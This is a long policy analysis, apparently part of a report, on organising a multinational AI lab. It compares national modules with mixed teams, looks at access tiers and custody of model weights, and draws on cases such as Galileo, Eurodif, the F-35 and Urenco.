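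Members that prefer national modules can reduce the delay by approving whole classes of change in advance. The agreement might let D's engineers request up to a tenth of the tokens in C's final phase of training, or let A replace any source with a cleaner version, without further government approval. If eight of the ten blocking changes fell within these limits and took half a day each, and the other two still took 20 days each, the total delay would be 44 days instead of 200. But C's government would have to let engineers from another country direct part of the work on its machines.

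## Deciding what lesser members may see

Meetings and delays burden every member, but limits on access fall mostly on some of them. If E pays a fifth of the example lab's budget and its engineers can't open files that A's engineers use every day, E's government will have to explain why to its own parliament. A founding treaty may rank the members openly, but a ranking can also develop without anyone planning it.

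### How tiers arise

If each country takes one stage, its stage determines its tier. After five years of pretraining, C is much closer to having its own model than E is after five years of evaluation. C will probably also attract more researchers and companies, because pretraining gets much of the credit when a model does well. E agreed to take evaluation and hasn't been refused anything, so it has no rule to contest. It can only ask for a different stage, and C's head start makes that harder to justify every year.

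In mixed teams, the tiers come from who gets which job. A clearance rule or an export law may keep some nationals out of certain jobs, and managers may trust people from some countries more. Chance can also leave a country out. Suppose five member countries each have 20 nationals on a team, and the lab picks five people from it for a compartment without regard to nationality. The chance that every country has someone inside is only about 4% (20^5 divided by C(100, 5)), and the government of a country with nobody inside may take offence.

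One such gap is therefore poor evidence of bias, but a pattern across compartments is better. A given member has nobody in one compartment 32% of the time, but nobody in any of five only about once in 300 times (0.32^5). The lab should give all its members these counts, because otherwise each government will mainly notice the compartments that exclude its own people.

### Faultlines

Unequal access does more harm when it follows some other difference between colleagues, according to a theory that Dora Lau and Keith Murnighan proposed in *Demographic Diversity and Faultlines* (1998). A faultline is a hypothetical line that could split a group into subgroups whose members are alike in several ways at once. A team has one obvious dividing line if half its members are older and from A and the other half are younger and from C. If both countries sent people of all ages, age and nationality would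 cut across each other. Lau and Murnighan expected more conflict in the first team, where age and nationality line up, though both teams are equally diverse.

Access to secrets can be one of these characteristics. Sherry Thatcher and colleagues proposed a measure of faultline strength in 2003. For each way of dividing a team in two, it compares the variation between the subgroups with the total variation, and the highest ratio is the team's score:

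strength = variation between the subgroups / total variation.

For example, a team might have ten pretraining engineers, five from A and five from C, with five of the ten able to open the data mixture. If we code nationality and access as 0 or 1, each variable has a total variation of 2.5 (10 × 0.5²), which makes 5 altogether. If all five people with access come from A, dividing the team by nationality accounts for all of the variation, and the strength is 1. If three come from A and two from C, the same division accounts for all of the 2.5 for nationality but only 0.1 of the 2.5 for access. The strength is then 2.6/5, or 0.52, although the same number of people have access.

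The evidence that faultlines do harm is more mixed than the theory suggests. Thatcher and Pankaj Patel retracted an early meta-analysis after finding errors that might affect its conclusions, according to Retraction Watch's *Doing the right thing*. Zhang and Chen (2023) later combined 96 studies in *How Surface-Level and Deep-Level Faultlines Influence Team Performance*, separating faultlines based on social characteristics, such as age, sex and nationality, from those based on education or job.

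| Relationship | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Social faultline and how well the team works together on its task | −0.085 |
| Education or job faultline and how well the team works together on its task | +0.173 |
| Members seeing the team as separate camps, and how well it works together | −0.321 |
| How well the team works together, and its performance | +0.334 |

The social faultline alone explains less than 1% of the differences between teams (0.085²), while the perception of camps explains about 10%. Mixing nationalities therefore poses little risk to a lab in itself, but the risk is considerable if staff come to think of themselves as national camps. These are only correlations, though, and team members rated both camps and cooperation, so people who already got on badly may have been quicker to see camps.

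Zhang and Chen also found that visible differences of all kinds mattered less with time. The correlation between these differences and the formation of camps was 0.254 in teams that lasted under a year and 0.083 in older ones, where it was too small to distinguish from zero. That is encouraging for a lab that expects to keep its teams together for years, although an access rule would remind people of their nationality every time they couldn't open a file.

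Jehn and Bezrukova (2010), in *The faultline activation process and the effects of activated faultlines*, found that the way a group distributes entitlements among its members can turn a possible division into one that people notice. Groups that noticed a division were more likely to form coalitions, had more conflict and performed worse, but a strong shared identity weakened the effect on coalitions and conflict. Permission to read a secret file is an entitlement, so the theory gives a mixed lab a practical reason not to let access follow nationality.

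It also applies to national modules, where each country has its own site and job. Polzer, Crisp and Jarvenpaa (2006), in *Extending the Faultline Model to Geographically Dispersed Teams*, studied 45 teams of graduate students from ten countries. Divisions between sites increased conflict and reduced trust, and they were stronger when everyone at a site had the same nationality. Students on a project have much less at stake than a national laboratory, and the positive correlation for job differences suggests that a clear division of labour has some benefits. Still, keeping nationalities apart by giving each country one stage does not avoid the problem.

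### Tiers in the main proposals

Belfield's US-led partnership would rank its members openly. Its model is the F-35 fighter programme, whose partner levels reflect how much a country pays, how much technology it receives, whether its firms can bid for work and how early it gets the aircraft. Belfield considers consensus, one vote per country and votes weighted by contribution, but thinks all three risk gridlock or the United States being outvoted. The United States would therefore probably decide after notifying or consulting its allies. They could object or withdraw, which Belfield expects to give them some influence because they control much of the chip supply chain. The United States would host and secure the computing clusters.

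*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, would give the allies votes. Forethought presents the plan as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and votes, and eight other founding members would share 15%, an average of just under 2% each. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models themselves would share 10%, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%. Most questions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone.

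Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the vote and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States and the other eight founders together hold 67%, just over the threshold, so at the start almost any founder could block a major decision that later members didn't support. But companies would have no votes. If they bought the whole 23% and the count left out their shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and could reach two-thirds alone. The other founders would then be protected only by the rule that six of the nine must agree. The voting clause of the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes only the two-thirds vote, so a founder with 2% should insist on restoring the six-of-nine rule.

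In Leicht's coalition, the lower tier is made up of states that pay for guaranteed access without joining. Leicht would put their access "one rung below the coalition members" and deny them full votes to keep decisions manageable. About seven founders from different participating countries would lead the lab. Seven posts can't cover 27 EU states, Canada and Australia, so even full members would differ in how close they were to the research.

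All three proposals mainly cover the rights of governments rather than what an individual engineer could access. A country with a full vote in the council could have nobody in the compartment that holds the data mixture, while several nationals of a country without a vote could know the mixture from memory.

### Britain and Galileo

A government that wants more access has a reason to sound offended, so its complaints alone are weak evidence of resentment. They are more convincing if the government keeps making them after the bargaining ends, or gives something up because of them. Britain did both over Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system.

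Galileo has an open signal for everyone and an encrypted one, the Public Regulated Service, for governments, armed forces and emergency services. EU rules, which Britain helped write, reserve the most sensitive work on the encrypted signal for member states. In 2018, while Britain was still a member, the European Commission began excluding it and its companies from this work, according to Science|Business' *Government seeks fallback option*.

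The Register's *Galileo, here we go again* (2018) reported that Britain would keep Galileo's open signal and should be able to use the encrypted one as an outside country. Guto Bebb, a defence minister, told a UK parliamentary committee that Britain also wanted contracts in the secure part of the system and a "sovereign understanding of how the system works". Forces News explained that Britain needed detailed technical information before it could rely on the signal for military use, and that the EU would give this information only to its members.

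Much of what followed was ordinary bargaining. A government witness told the UK Parliament that the British proposal was "ambitious, but it should be negotiable". Bebb's suggestion that the exclusion put future intelligence cooperation in doubt was both a complaint and a threat. In August 2018 the government set aside £92 million to study a British alternative, though Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy* quotes it as still preferring to stay in Galileo.

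European Sources Online's *UK can be excluded from Galileo Public Regulated Service* also finds real anger in the British government's technical note. In late 2018 the government gave up on the encrypted signal rather than accept it on the EU's terms. In a later exchange in UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Debate*, the MP Lyn Brown complained that £1.2 billion of British investment might have been wasted, and the minister Stuart Andrew blamed the EU for withholding information. By then he had little to gain from the EU by complaining, but he did have a domestic critic to answer.

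Parallel Parliament's *Global Navigation Satellite Systems* gives an early cost estimate for the alternative of £3 billion to £5 billion over ten years, followed by running costs of about £200 million a year, roughly what staying in Galileo would have cost. The government dropped the plan in September 2020 without launching a satellite. Britain relied on the United States instead of the EU. Its forces had access to the secure American GPS signal by March 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Galileo System* (2025).

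A defence ministry in the example lab could make the same demand. Even with a guaranteed right to use the model, the ministry might refuse to use it for sensitive work unless it knew what was in the training data and how the graders worked, because either could hide a weakness.

### Iran and Eurodif

Iran had such a guarantee and never benefited from it. In 1973, France and several other countries set up a company called Eurodif to enrich uranium for power stations. The partners paid for a plant at Tricastin in southern France and were entitled to shares of its output, but France kept the enrichment technology to itself. Iran acquired an indirect 10% stake in 1975, after Sweden pulled out, and lent $1 billion towards the plant.

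After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled most of the nuclear programme, stopped its payments to Eurodif and asked for the loan back. It later changed its mind and asked for enriched uranium as well. France refused, arguing that the supply contract had lapsed. The two countries settled the financial dispute in 1991, and France repaid the loan with interest. Iran kept its stake in Eurodif but received no uranium from it.

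When Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz became public in 2002, Iranian officials cited Eurodif to defend it. They argued that a country could pay for a foreign plant, own part of it and still get nothing, so Iran had to enrich uranium at home. This argument leaves out Iran's part in ending the arrangement, and France had repaid the money more than a decade earlier. The argument was also convenient for Iran, which was negotiating over a programme it wanted to keep.

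The grievance may still have been sincere. Iran began its secret work on centrifuges in the 1980s, while the dispute was going on, but it was also at war with Iraq and had other reasons to want the technology. We can't tell how much the Eurodif dispute contributed. But it gave Iran an argument that other governments found hard to dismiss, and Iran was still using it 30 years after buying its stake. An AI lab that cuts off a lower-tier member could give that member a similar argument for a national programme with fewer safeguards.

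### Britain and the F-35's software

The F-35 programme sorted its eight foreign partners into levels according to what they paid towards development.

| Level | Partners | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Britain | About $2 billion |
| 2 | Italy and the Netherlands | About $1 billion and $800 million |
| 3 | Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway, and Turkey until its removal | Roughly $110 million to $175 million each |

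Even with its place at the top, Britain had to press for enough technical information, including software source code, to maintain and upgrade the aircraft without American permission. In March 2006 Lord Drayson, the minister in charge of buying military equipment, told a US Senate committee that Britain would not be able to buy the F-35 without this information. In May President Bush and Tony Blair announced that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade and maintain the aircraft independently, and Britain signed up to the next phase in December.

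This looks much more like bargaining than resentment. Drayson made the demand when Britain could withhold its signature, and the government went on to buy the aircraft without getting all it had asked for. In 2009 an American official on the programme told Reuters that no partner would receive the source code. British staff instead work in a shared laboratory at an American air base in Florida, where they prepare the files that help the aircraft recognise threats.

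The laboratory lets a partner adapt a system to its own needs without seeing all of it, much as remote post-training would in an AI lab. But Britain had paid more than ten times as much as any Level 3 partner and got the same answer about the source code. If the example lab sells higher tiers for money, it should state beforehand which secrets it won't share at any price.

### Switzerland and EU research

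The EU's research programmes contain few secrets, but the EU has twice reduced Switzerland's access to them. In February 2014 Swiss voters backed limits on immigration, and their government then declined to sign an agreement extending free movement to Croatia. The EU suspended talks on Switzerland's participation in Horizon 2020, its research programme at the time. Swiss researchers regained some of their access that September and the rest in 2017, after Switzerland ratified the agreement.

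In May 2021 Switzerland ended negotiations on a wider treaty, and the EU did not admit it to the next programme, Horizon Europe. Swiss researchers could still join many projects if their own government paid, but they could not lead them or win grants from the European Research Council, so the Swiss government funded replacement grants. Negotiators concluded the wider talks in December 2024, and Swiss researchers could apply for most of the programme again in 2025. The two sides signed a formal agreement that November.

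Both governments were bargaining, and the EU was using research as leverage on other issues. The resentment is easier to see among scientists. In 2022 Swiss and British universities backed a campaign to keep research out of such disputes. They wanted the grants, but they had no part in the disagreements over immigration or the treaty.

A Swiss laboratory could not have done anything to restore its access, because the dispute was unrelated to its work. The founders of an AI lab may also be tempted to use access as leverage in unrelated disputes, because a government that depends on the model would feel the pressure. Engineers from that country could then lose their roles over a fishing dispute, for example, and that risk would give them good reason to look for another employer.

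### What tiers protect

Tiers do serve a purpose, because sharing methods more widely can make leaks more likely. When Iran bought into Eurodif, another enrichment company, Urenco, was sharing centrifuge technology among its British, Dutch and German partners. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, saw designs that his clearance did not cover and took what he had learned to Pakistan in 1975. His network later sold centrifuge designs to Iran. Iran got nothing from Eurodif, which it partly owned, but benefited from the leak at Urenco, which shared its methods more widely. Khan's case supports enforcing access by role more than ranking countries, because the rules already barred him from much of what he saw.

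With tiers, the lab can also admit countries that the other members would not accept as equals. A country with cheap electricity but a weak security service could host machines without seeing the training code. Forethought would even invite China to invest as a non-founding member. Washington seems very unlikely to agree to that if every member had the same access.

How far tiers reduce leakage depends on whether the lab can predict which member will leave. Suppose it opens a secret with five holders only to nationals of A, B and C. If all five members are equally likely to leave, the one that leaves is A, B or C 60% of the time, and it then takes at least one holder home in 88% of cases. Excluding two members therefore reduces the share of departures that leak the secret only modestly, from 68% to 53%.

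If D and E instead each have an 8% chance of leaving in a given year and the other three each have about 1.3%, the expected number of departures stays the same. D and E account for four-fifths of them, though, so the secret leaks in only 18% of cases. But the lab would have to be right about which members are unreliable. Few founders in 2002 would have expected Turkey to leave the F-35 programme over a Russian missile system.

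Tiers may also make members more likely to leave. If each of the five would otherwise have a 4% chance of leaving each year, and resentment doubles that chance for D and E, the chance of at least one departure within five years rises from 64% to 76%. Neither D nor E could take the secret, but the lab would lose a fifth of its money and staff with each departure. Even while everyone stays, the lab chooses the five holders from 60 people instead of 100, so on average two of the five best candidates are ineligible.

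### Making a lower tier easier to accept

Publishing the criteria for access is the easiest improvement. *Structuring Reality through the Faultlines Lens* (Antino, Rico and Thatcher, 2018) followed 41 teams in a Spanish healthcare organisation. Where members saw their team as divided, they thought it less fair and quarrelled more over status, and performance suffered. The damage to their sense of fairness was smaller in teams with a clear formal structure. An AI lab could publish what each tier requires, such as a national vetting service that meets a common standard, or a law against passing on the lab's secrets. Published criteria may not prevent resentment, though. Britain had helped to write Galileo's rules but was still angry when they applied to it.

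Members also need a way to move up. The criteria should cover things a country can change, and each member should have a date for its next review, so that E knows it can enter the mixture compartment a year after its vetting service passes inspection. Forethought's treaty would be an interim arrangement, with permanent terms due within five years of the project's success or by 2045, whichever comes first. Its model is Intelsat, a satellite consortium that began in 1964 with an American share of about 61%. Intelsat's permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and tied shares to how much each country used the satellites, and the American share fell. Leicht, by contrast, suggests that latecomers pay more to join, which rewards early commitment but would give them a lasting grievance if they also received lower access.

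Individual engineers should be able to appeal, as well as governments. If the lab refuses an engineer from E a place in a compartment, a panel with no one from her country or her manager's country could review the decision within, say, 30 days. The difficult cases will rest on intelligence that one member won't show to the others. British courts sometimes handle secret evidence by using special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the evidence and argue for a person who can't see it. A lab could do the same, although the member that supplied the intelligence would have to trust the advocate.

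Granting access by role and clearance is the most effective way to keep access from depending on nationality. NATO offers a precedent, because each member state vets its own nationals to a common standard and the others accept the result. The lab may still have to consider nationality under deemed-export rules. A clearance also can't establish that an engineer's government will never put pressure on her family, even if it shows that she has no debts or suspicious contacts. For a few secrets, such as the data mixture, the lab may decide to exclude some nationals for that reason. It should then say so openly, because people will recognize the exclusion if no citizen of E ever gets clearance.

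Finally, lesser members need guaranteed use of the finished model, and Eurodif shows that a promise is worth little when another country controls the plant. Belfield describes two ways to provide it. Members could use the model through a central service, which keeps the weights in one place but lets the host cut members off. Or licensed organisations in each country could hold the weights and run the model, under monitoring to prevent copying. A local copy is a far stronger guarantee for E, but it gives a less trusted member a chance to steal the lab's most expensive product. One compromise is to give lower-tier members a copy of the previous model and central access to the latest one. If the host cut E off, E would lose a few months of progress but could keep its hospitals and ministries running.

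## Combining the two arrangements and choosing between them

Most labs could use both arrangements, each for different parts of the work. Poland can collect Polish text, for example, while people from every member country train the model. A lab that assigns each stage to one country, but has a second country that can also do pretraining, has already begun to share the work. The founders have to decide which parts to give to mixed teams, which to leave to single countries, and who holds the finished weights.

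### Ways to combine them

In one combination, each member collects text in its own languages and writes its own secret tests for the final evaluation, while a mixed core team chooses the data mixture, trains the model and measures it every day. All nine daily exchanges in the example lab's dependency table then happen inside the core. A member that leaves takes its text and tests with it, but the others could probably replace both within about three months. The drawback is that every member has people in the core, which contains most of what is worth stealing.

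Members that want different models can limit the shared core to pretraining and then post-train their own versions, like the "flag carriers" that Tan and colleagues imagine. Each government decides how its model answers questions about its own laws and history, without paying for a whole base model. But the example lab's 100 post-training staff would split into five teams of 20 that repeat much of each other's work, and no base model could suit all five equally well. Each team would also need the base weights, so a departing member could keep a working model unless the post-training ran on joint machines. A lab aiming for the frontier should probably keep the expensive general post-training in the core and leave its members only the final adaptation to their languages and public services.

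A lab that prefers national modules can give some stages two owners. In the example lab, the other countries can replace data and evaluation quickly, so the lab might add second owners only for the remaining three stages. B and C would share training systems, C and D pretraining, and D and E post-training. The chance of losing at least one of these stages within five years would fall from 46% to 9%. A country's departure would leak 32% of the lab's secrets on average, compared with 40% in the full ring, and the lab would pay for three extra teams instead of five.

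A mixed lab can also keep a few facts in very small compartments. If only two people, from different countries, know the data mixture, a country's departure leaks it 40% of the time but never leaves the lab without it. But if the other 98 people on the team each ask one 20-minute question a fortnight, each holder spends about eight hours a week answering. A lab can spare that time for one or two secrets per team, but hardly for ten.

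### Dividing custody of the weights

Forethought proposes a safeguard that would work with any of these combinations. The project would encrypt the model's weights, give a part to each of the nine founding members, and allow decryption only if two-thirds of them agreed. Cutting the file into nine pieces would not achieve this, because the loss of one piece would leave a gap in the model. Cryptographers have had a better method since 1979, when Adi Shamir published a scheme for sharing a secret. The lab encrypts the weights with a key, which is simply a large number, and hides the key in a formula:

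f(x) = key + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵.

The lab picks the other coefficients at random, gives each founder the value of f at a different x, and destroys the original. Any six founders can work out the formula from their values and recover the key, f(0). Five founders learn nothing about the key, provided the lab does the arithmetic with remainders, as Shamir's scheme requires.

This encryption protects a stored copy well, but the chips need the decrypted weights whenever the model trains or answers a question. Forethought wants to stop the United States from taking full control of the data centres once the project has succeeded, but at that point the weights would probably be in the memory of machines on American soil. Forethought's other safeguard, kill switches that the leaders of all the founding members could reach, would then matter more than the encryption, because cutting the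 power clears the memory and leaves only encrypted copies. Some chips can also hide data from their own administrators, but a government that holds the building has plenty of time to attack them. Forethought proposes the encryption only "if technically feasible", and its draft treaty mentions neither the encryption nor the switches.

A shutdown switch that any founder can use alone gives the lab nine new choke points. If each government had a 1% chance a year of using it in a quarrel, the lab would have an almost 9% risk of shutdown each year. Requiring two governments to act together would cut this to about 0.3%, if they decided independently, but would also slow the response to a real seizure.

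The lab also has to keep access to its model after members leave. In the example lab, a two-thirds threshold means four of the five members. If former members refuse to help, two departures lock the other three out of the model. The chance of this within five years is 23%. A threshold of three members lowers the chance to 4.7% but lets any three open the weights without the other two. The lab can keep the higher threshold if it issues a new key and new shares after the first departure, while the four remaining members can still open the old copy. These measures don't protect the lab's methods.

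### Urenco

Urenco is the longest-running combination of joint and national work on a secret technology. It enriches uranium with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate lighter atoms from heavier ones. The same machines can make the slightly enriched uranium used in power stations and the highly enriched uranium used in bombs. Urenco had about 29% of the world's enrichment capacity in 2022, based on figures in the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*.

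Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970. Each was already developing centrifuges, but none expected to supply its own power stations at a competitive cost, according to an expert report published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2005). The treaty, printed in the UK government's *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971), entitles each country to an equal interest in the joint enterprises. A Joint Committee, in which each government has one vote, decides unanimously on secrecy, transfers of technology and the sites of major plants. A member that wants to start a new commercial research programme on centrifuges must first offer it to the joint enterprise, which has four months to accept. After the treaty's first ten years, any member could leave on a year's notice but would still have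 to protect classified information.

Urenco's founders meant to develop one centrifuge together, but each had spent heavily on its own design and none wanted to give it up, so in 1974 they agreed to continue separately. They had also planned to invest equally in every plant, but by the mid-1970s the country hosting a plant was putting up two-thirds of the money, and its share later rose to 90%. Through the late 1970s and the 1980s, Urenco worked as three national companies. Each could design, make and run centrifuges, so every part of the work had two backups, but the partners paid for much of it three times.

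In 1993 Urenco reorganised as one company with its headquarters in Britain, and concentrated plant design in Britain, manufacturing in the Netherlands and research in Germany. This was close to one stage per country, except that a single management ran all three. The division also made leaving more difficult. The IAEA's experts thought a departing country could keep its existing plant running, but would find it much harder to make centrifuges for a new one or to restart research. An AI lab could not copy this division for its core work, because a centrifuge design probably changes far less often than a training recipe.

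None of the three countries has left. The entry for the *Agreement on collaboration in the development and exploitation of the gas centrifuge* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty database, lists the three original parties and no withdrawals. If each country had a 4% chance of leaving each year, as in the example lab, the chance of all three staying for the 45 years since the exit clause took effect would be about 0.4%. One likely reason they stayed is Urenco's steady business, which a lab two years away from its first model would not have. Britain lost access to the secure part of Galileo when it left the European Union, but it stayed in Urenco, which has its own treaty and did not require EU membership. An AI lab could get the same protection by not tying membership to the EU.

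The IAEA's experts particularly liked the separation of politics from business. The Joint Committee has no role in daily operations, according to Urenco's *Governance*, so its unanimity rule applies only to a few questions that rarely come up. An AI lab's council could likewise decide who may know a secret and where the machines are located, and leave the mix of training data to the engineers.

### How the centrifuge designs leaked

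Urenco's security failed in its first years. A. Q. Khan, who took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, worked for FDO, a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. According to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005), he visited the Almelo plant within a week of joining FDO in May 1972, with his employers' consent but without official clearance.

*Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British archive file on the affair, blames Dutch security rules and culture as well as Khan. Through a misunderstanding, FDO gave him secret documents, including details of a German centrifuge that he spent 16 days translating. It also let him take work home. The summary gives conflicting accounts of his clearance but is clearer about the Joint Committee, which had to approve any national of an outside country. A security officer never told the committee about Khan and later had to retire because of it.

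Security concerns ended Khan's work on centrifuges in 1975, but the partners took years to deal with the matter together. The Joint Committee discussed the allegations in June 1979, according to the record of the British Parliament (Hansard, 1979). In January 1980 the MP Tam Dalyell asked why the Dutch had kept quiet for four years after learning of the breaches. The prime minister replied that an internal Dutch report, which Britain had received in confidence, examined how far officials had understood what Khan was doing (Hansard, 1980). By March the Dutch government had sent a report on the affair to its parliament and expressed deep regret, according to a later entry in Hansard (1980).

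Separate national companies would not have prevented this, because a Dutch subcontractor exposed a German design. Members that share secrets depend on the weakest vetting among them, and on firms that most of them have never dealt with. For an AI lab, those firms would include data-labelling companies and maintenance contractors. Officials also vetted people for their ability to handle state secrets, and wrongly assumed that anyone who passed could be trusted with technology that other countries wanted for bombs. An AI lab could make the same mistake by clearing an engineer without asking whether his government is planning its own model.

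### Plants that are closed to their operators

By the early 2000s France wanted centrifuges, because its old enrichment plant used about 50 times as much energy as they would, but it had never had the technology. In 2003 the French company Areva, now Orano, agreed to buy half of the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which designs and makes Urenco's centrifuges. Pintat (2005) explains in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires étrangères*, a report to the French Senate, that Areva received a licence to use the technology while ETC remained the technology's only owner. Urenco and Areva share the company that makes their machines but still compete for customers.

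The four governments set the rules in the Treaty of Cardiff, printed in the UK government's *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007). Owning shares in ETC does not give anyone access to classified information. People who need it for their work must have clearance from a national agency, and nationals of other countries also need the four governments' unanimous consent. An agency that reasonably suspects a leak must promptly tell its partners, which the Dutch had not done in Khan's case.

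Hibbs and Rengifo (2013), in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, describe the resulting plants in Europe and the United States as "black boxes", which Urenco and Areva run without access to the technology inside. Safety regulators and the people who build the centrifuges are exceptions, since they have to know some of the design. The arrangement appears to work for enrichment, and *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2017) also judges it viable for future multinational plants.

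An AI lab could open a similar data centre in a lower-tier country. A local company would supply the power and deal with customers, and only the lab's own staff would touch the machines. However, the weights would be less safe than a centrifuge design. An operator can learn little about building a centrifuge from the enriched uranium, but a local company that saw the model's answers could use millions of them to train an imitation.

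Urenco's plant in New Mexico needed a separate treaty with the United States, and a 2011 agreement covered any later American plants. The text of that agreement is in the UK government's *Agreement regarding the Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations* (2012). It lets the United States classify data that such a plant produces as its own restricted data. The Europeans may see the data through a set procedure, but may not pass it to any other country without American consent. A multinational lab that trains in the United States should expect the US government to make a similar claim on its logs and checkpoints.

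### Five questions, in order

The founders can choose a combination by answering five questions. The order matters because an early answer can make a later question unnecessary.

1. Is secrecy an aim at all? The founders should list what they would refuse to publish a year after finding it. If the list is empty, they can ignore leakage and most of the access rules. If it contains only the weights, they need good custody more than they need compartments.
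2. How likely is each member to leave, and would several leave for the same reason? If the risk lies with one known member, the lab can keep that member out of a few compartments and never make it a sole owner. If nobody can tell which member is the risk, the lab should reduce the number of people who know each secret.
3. Which stages lack a second source? Wherever a takeover would last months longer than the others could carry on, the stage needs a second owner or a mixed team.
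4. How often do the stages have to change one another's work? With ten blocking changes a year, national modules lose more time than mixed teams once an approval takes over four days. Stages that change more often belong in the same team.
5. Which tiers will the members accept? The IAEA's experts distinguish full access to a technology, knowing how to assemble and maintain it, knowing how to operate it, and no access. The rough equivalents for a model are working on the training, post-training it, running it, and only sending it prompts. Each government should say in writing which of these it would accept, before anyone drafts a treaty.

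The last answer may contradict the second, for example if the member most likely to leave insists on full access. The founders then have to leave that member out, accept the leak, or decide that the secret matters less than they thought. The IAEA's experts found that Urenco's model suited partners that already had expertise, and that Eurodif's, in which France alone held the technology, was better where most partners had none. Founders can expect the same pattern in AI, where a country with a good laboratory will not accept an arrangement that only lets it send prompts to the model.

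### Three labs

A US-led project with allies, like those Belfield and Forethought describe, would want secrecy, and all five questions would apply to it. Any ally's departure would harm the project, but a US departure would probably end it, because in Forethought's plan the United States has 52% of the equity and hosts half the machines. Most of all, the project lacks a second host, so the machines outside the United States should be able to finish a training run without American help.

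The stages exchange work daily, which favours mixed teams in one place. But Forethought would contract the development out to one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The allies could then have money and votes in the project but hardly any engineers. Eurodif's partners were in this position when their plant needed a new technology. The IAEA's experts note that the partners had to rely entirely on France's confidential assessment of the risks. The allies should make mixed staffing a condition of the company's contract and get a standing export licence for their nationals before the work starts. In return, they could accept an American majority on ordinary decisions. If Washington refuses the licence, the allies would do better to handle data and evaluation in their own countries, leave the core work to the Americans, and set their payments accordingly.

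A coalition of middle powers would also have secrets, though fewer unique ones while it is behind the frontier. Several members could leave at around the same time, since Washington might press or court them together. Pretraining is the stage most likely to lack a second source. Mistral and Cohere have experience of it, but dividing so few people between two national teams could leave both too weak, which favors one mixed core team. The members will also want models that work well in their own languages, so they should keep their data collection and the final adaptation at home. Splitting custody of the weights and issuing new shares after every departure would suit a coalition that expects outside pressure.

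Tan and colleagues would in effect build the national parts first. Their company would start by creating demand for existing open models and would plan a launch with a public project such as Swiss AI or OpenEuroLLM, because its first product doesn't have to be a $2 billion frontier model. This order lets governments find out how well they work together before there is much worth stealing. But it postpones the core, which is the hardest part to build and the main reason for pooling money.

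For an open European research lab, which the European Future AI Initiative may become, the answer to the first question would be no. The lab would need compartments only for unreleased tests and personal data, and a departing member would take little that isn't already public. The lab could still lose the people who know how to keep a large run going, or lose a supercomputer if a member withdraws it. Mixed teams at one or two sites would reduce the first risk, and having time on machines in two countries would reduce the second. The members would probably argue more about which city gets the lab and who leads the groups than about files. If the lab later trains a model it does not want to publish, it will have to start again from the first question, and its staff will already have been free to read everything.

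### The example lab under four arrangements

The example lab allows a direct comparison. For the mixed core, suppose that training systems, pretraining and post-training have 60 people from each member. Each member also keeps 20 people on its own data and 20 on its own tests. Three-fifths of the lab's secrets are then in the core and two-fifths at the national edges. If five people know each core secret, a departure leaks

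0.6 × 68% + 0.4 × 20% ≈ 49%

of the total. For the delay, suppose that nine of the ten blocking changes stay inside the core and one crosses its edge. Approvals then take 8 days with a weekly board (9 × 0.5 + 3.5), or about 25 if national agencies handle the one that crosses. The core also loses 35 days to the daily friction of a mixed team.

| | National modules | Modules with second sources (full ring) | Mixed teams | Mixed core, national edges |
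|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets that leak when one member leaves | 20%, or 28% if owners learn a tenth of the other stages' secrets | 40% | 68% with five holders, 36% with two | 49% with five holders in the core, 30% with two |
| Chance that the others lose a given secret when one member leaves | 20% | None | 0.02% with five holders | 0.02% in the core, 20% at the edges |
| Chance of losing a stage within five years | 64% | 14% | 4.7%, if a team fails once three members have left (judgement) | 4.7% for the core, on the same basis (judgement) |
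| Delay in a year's work | 35 to 200 days | 35 to 200 days, plus time to keep two teams in step (judgement) | 40 days | 43 to 60 days (judgement) |
| Members with nobody in pretraining | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | None | None |
| Extra running cost | Low (judgement) | High (judgement) | Medium (judgement) | Medium (judgement) |
| Resentment over access | High, and growing each year (judgement) | Fairly high (judgement) | Depends on who is in the compartments (judgement) | Moderate (judgement) |

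The unmarked entries follow from the lab's invented numbers, and the delays also depend on guessed approval times.

National modules leak least in the table, but a little knowledge shared between stages could erase that advantage. If owners learn 12% of the other stages' secrets through handovers, a departure leaks 30%, the same as from a mixed core in which two people know each secret. A real core could not limit every secret to two people, because every pretraining engineer needs the record of failed runs, so 49% is a more realistic figure for a mixed core.

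The two closest options are the mixed core and the ring of modules with second sources. The ring leaks somewhat less, at 40%, but is about three times as likely to lose a stage. They differ more in delay. The mixed core's delay stays within a narrow range, while the ring could lose more than half a year if its governments insist on approving changes themselves. Members that trust a weekly board of engineers to approve changes could reasonably choose the ring. For most others the mixed core looks better, provided they can accept that every government will have people who know how the lab trains its models.

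### Signs that the division is failing

A lab should normally try changing an approval rule before moving a stage to another country, because it can change a rule within a week, while moving a stage takes months.

In a lab with national modules, the clearest warning sign is that ordinary changes take too long. If the average passes four days, the members should let engineers approve whole classes of change. If that doesn't help within one model's development, they should move the data mixture into a joint team first, since it needs the most trials. Another warning sign is a country quietly redoing its neighbour's work, such as C filtering A's text again before every run. C may have good reasons, so the members should start with the acceptance test, which is evidently passing data that C can't use.

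Second sources usually decay without anyone noticing. The backup team's best people move to more interesting work, and the yearly drill takes longer or somebody postpones it. When this happens, the lab should give the backup team a real job, such as training the next small model, before it spends more on documentation.

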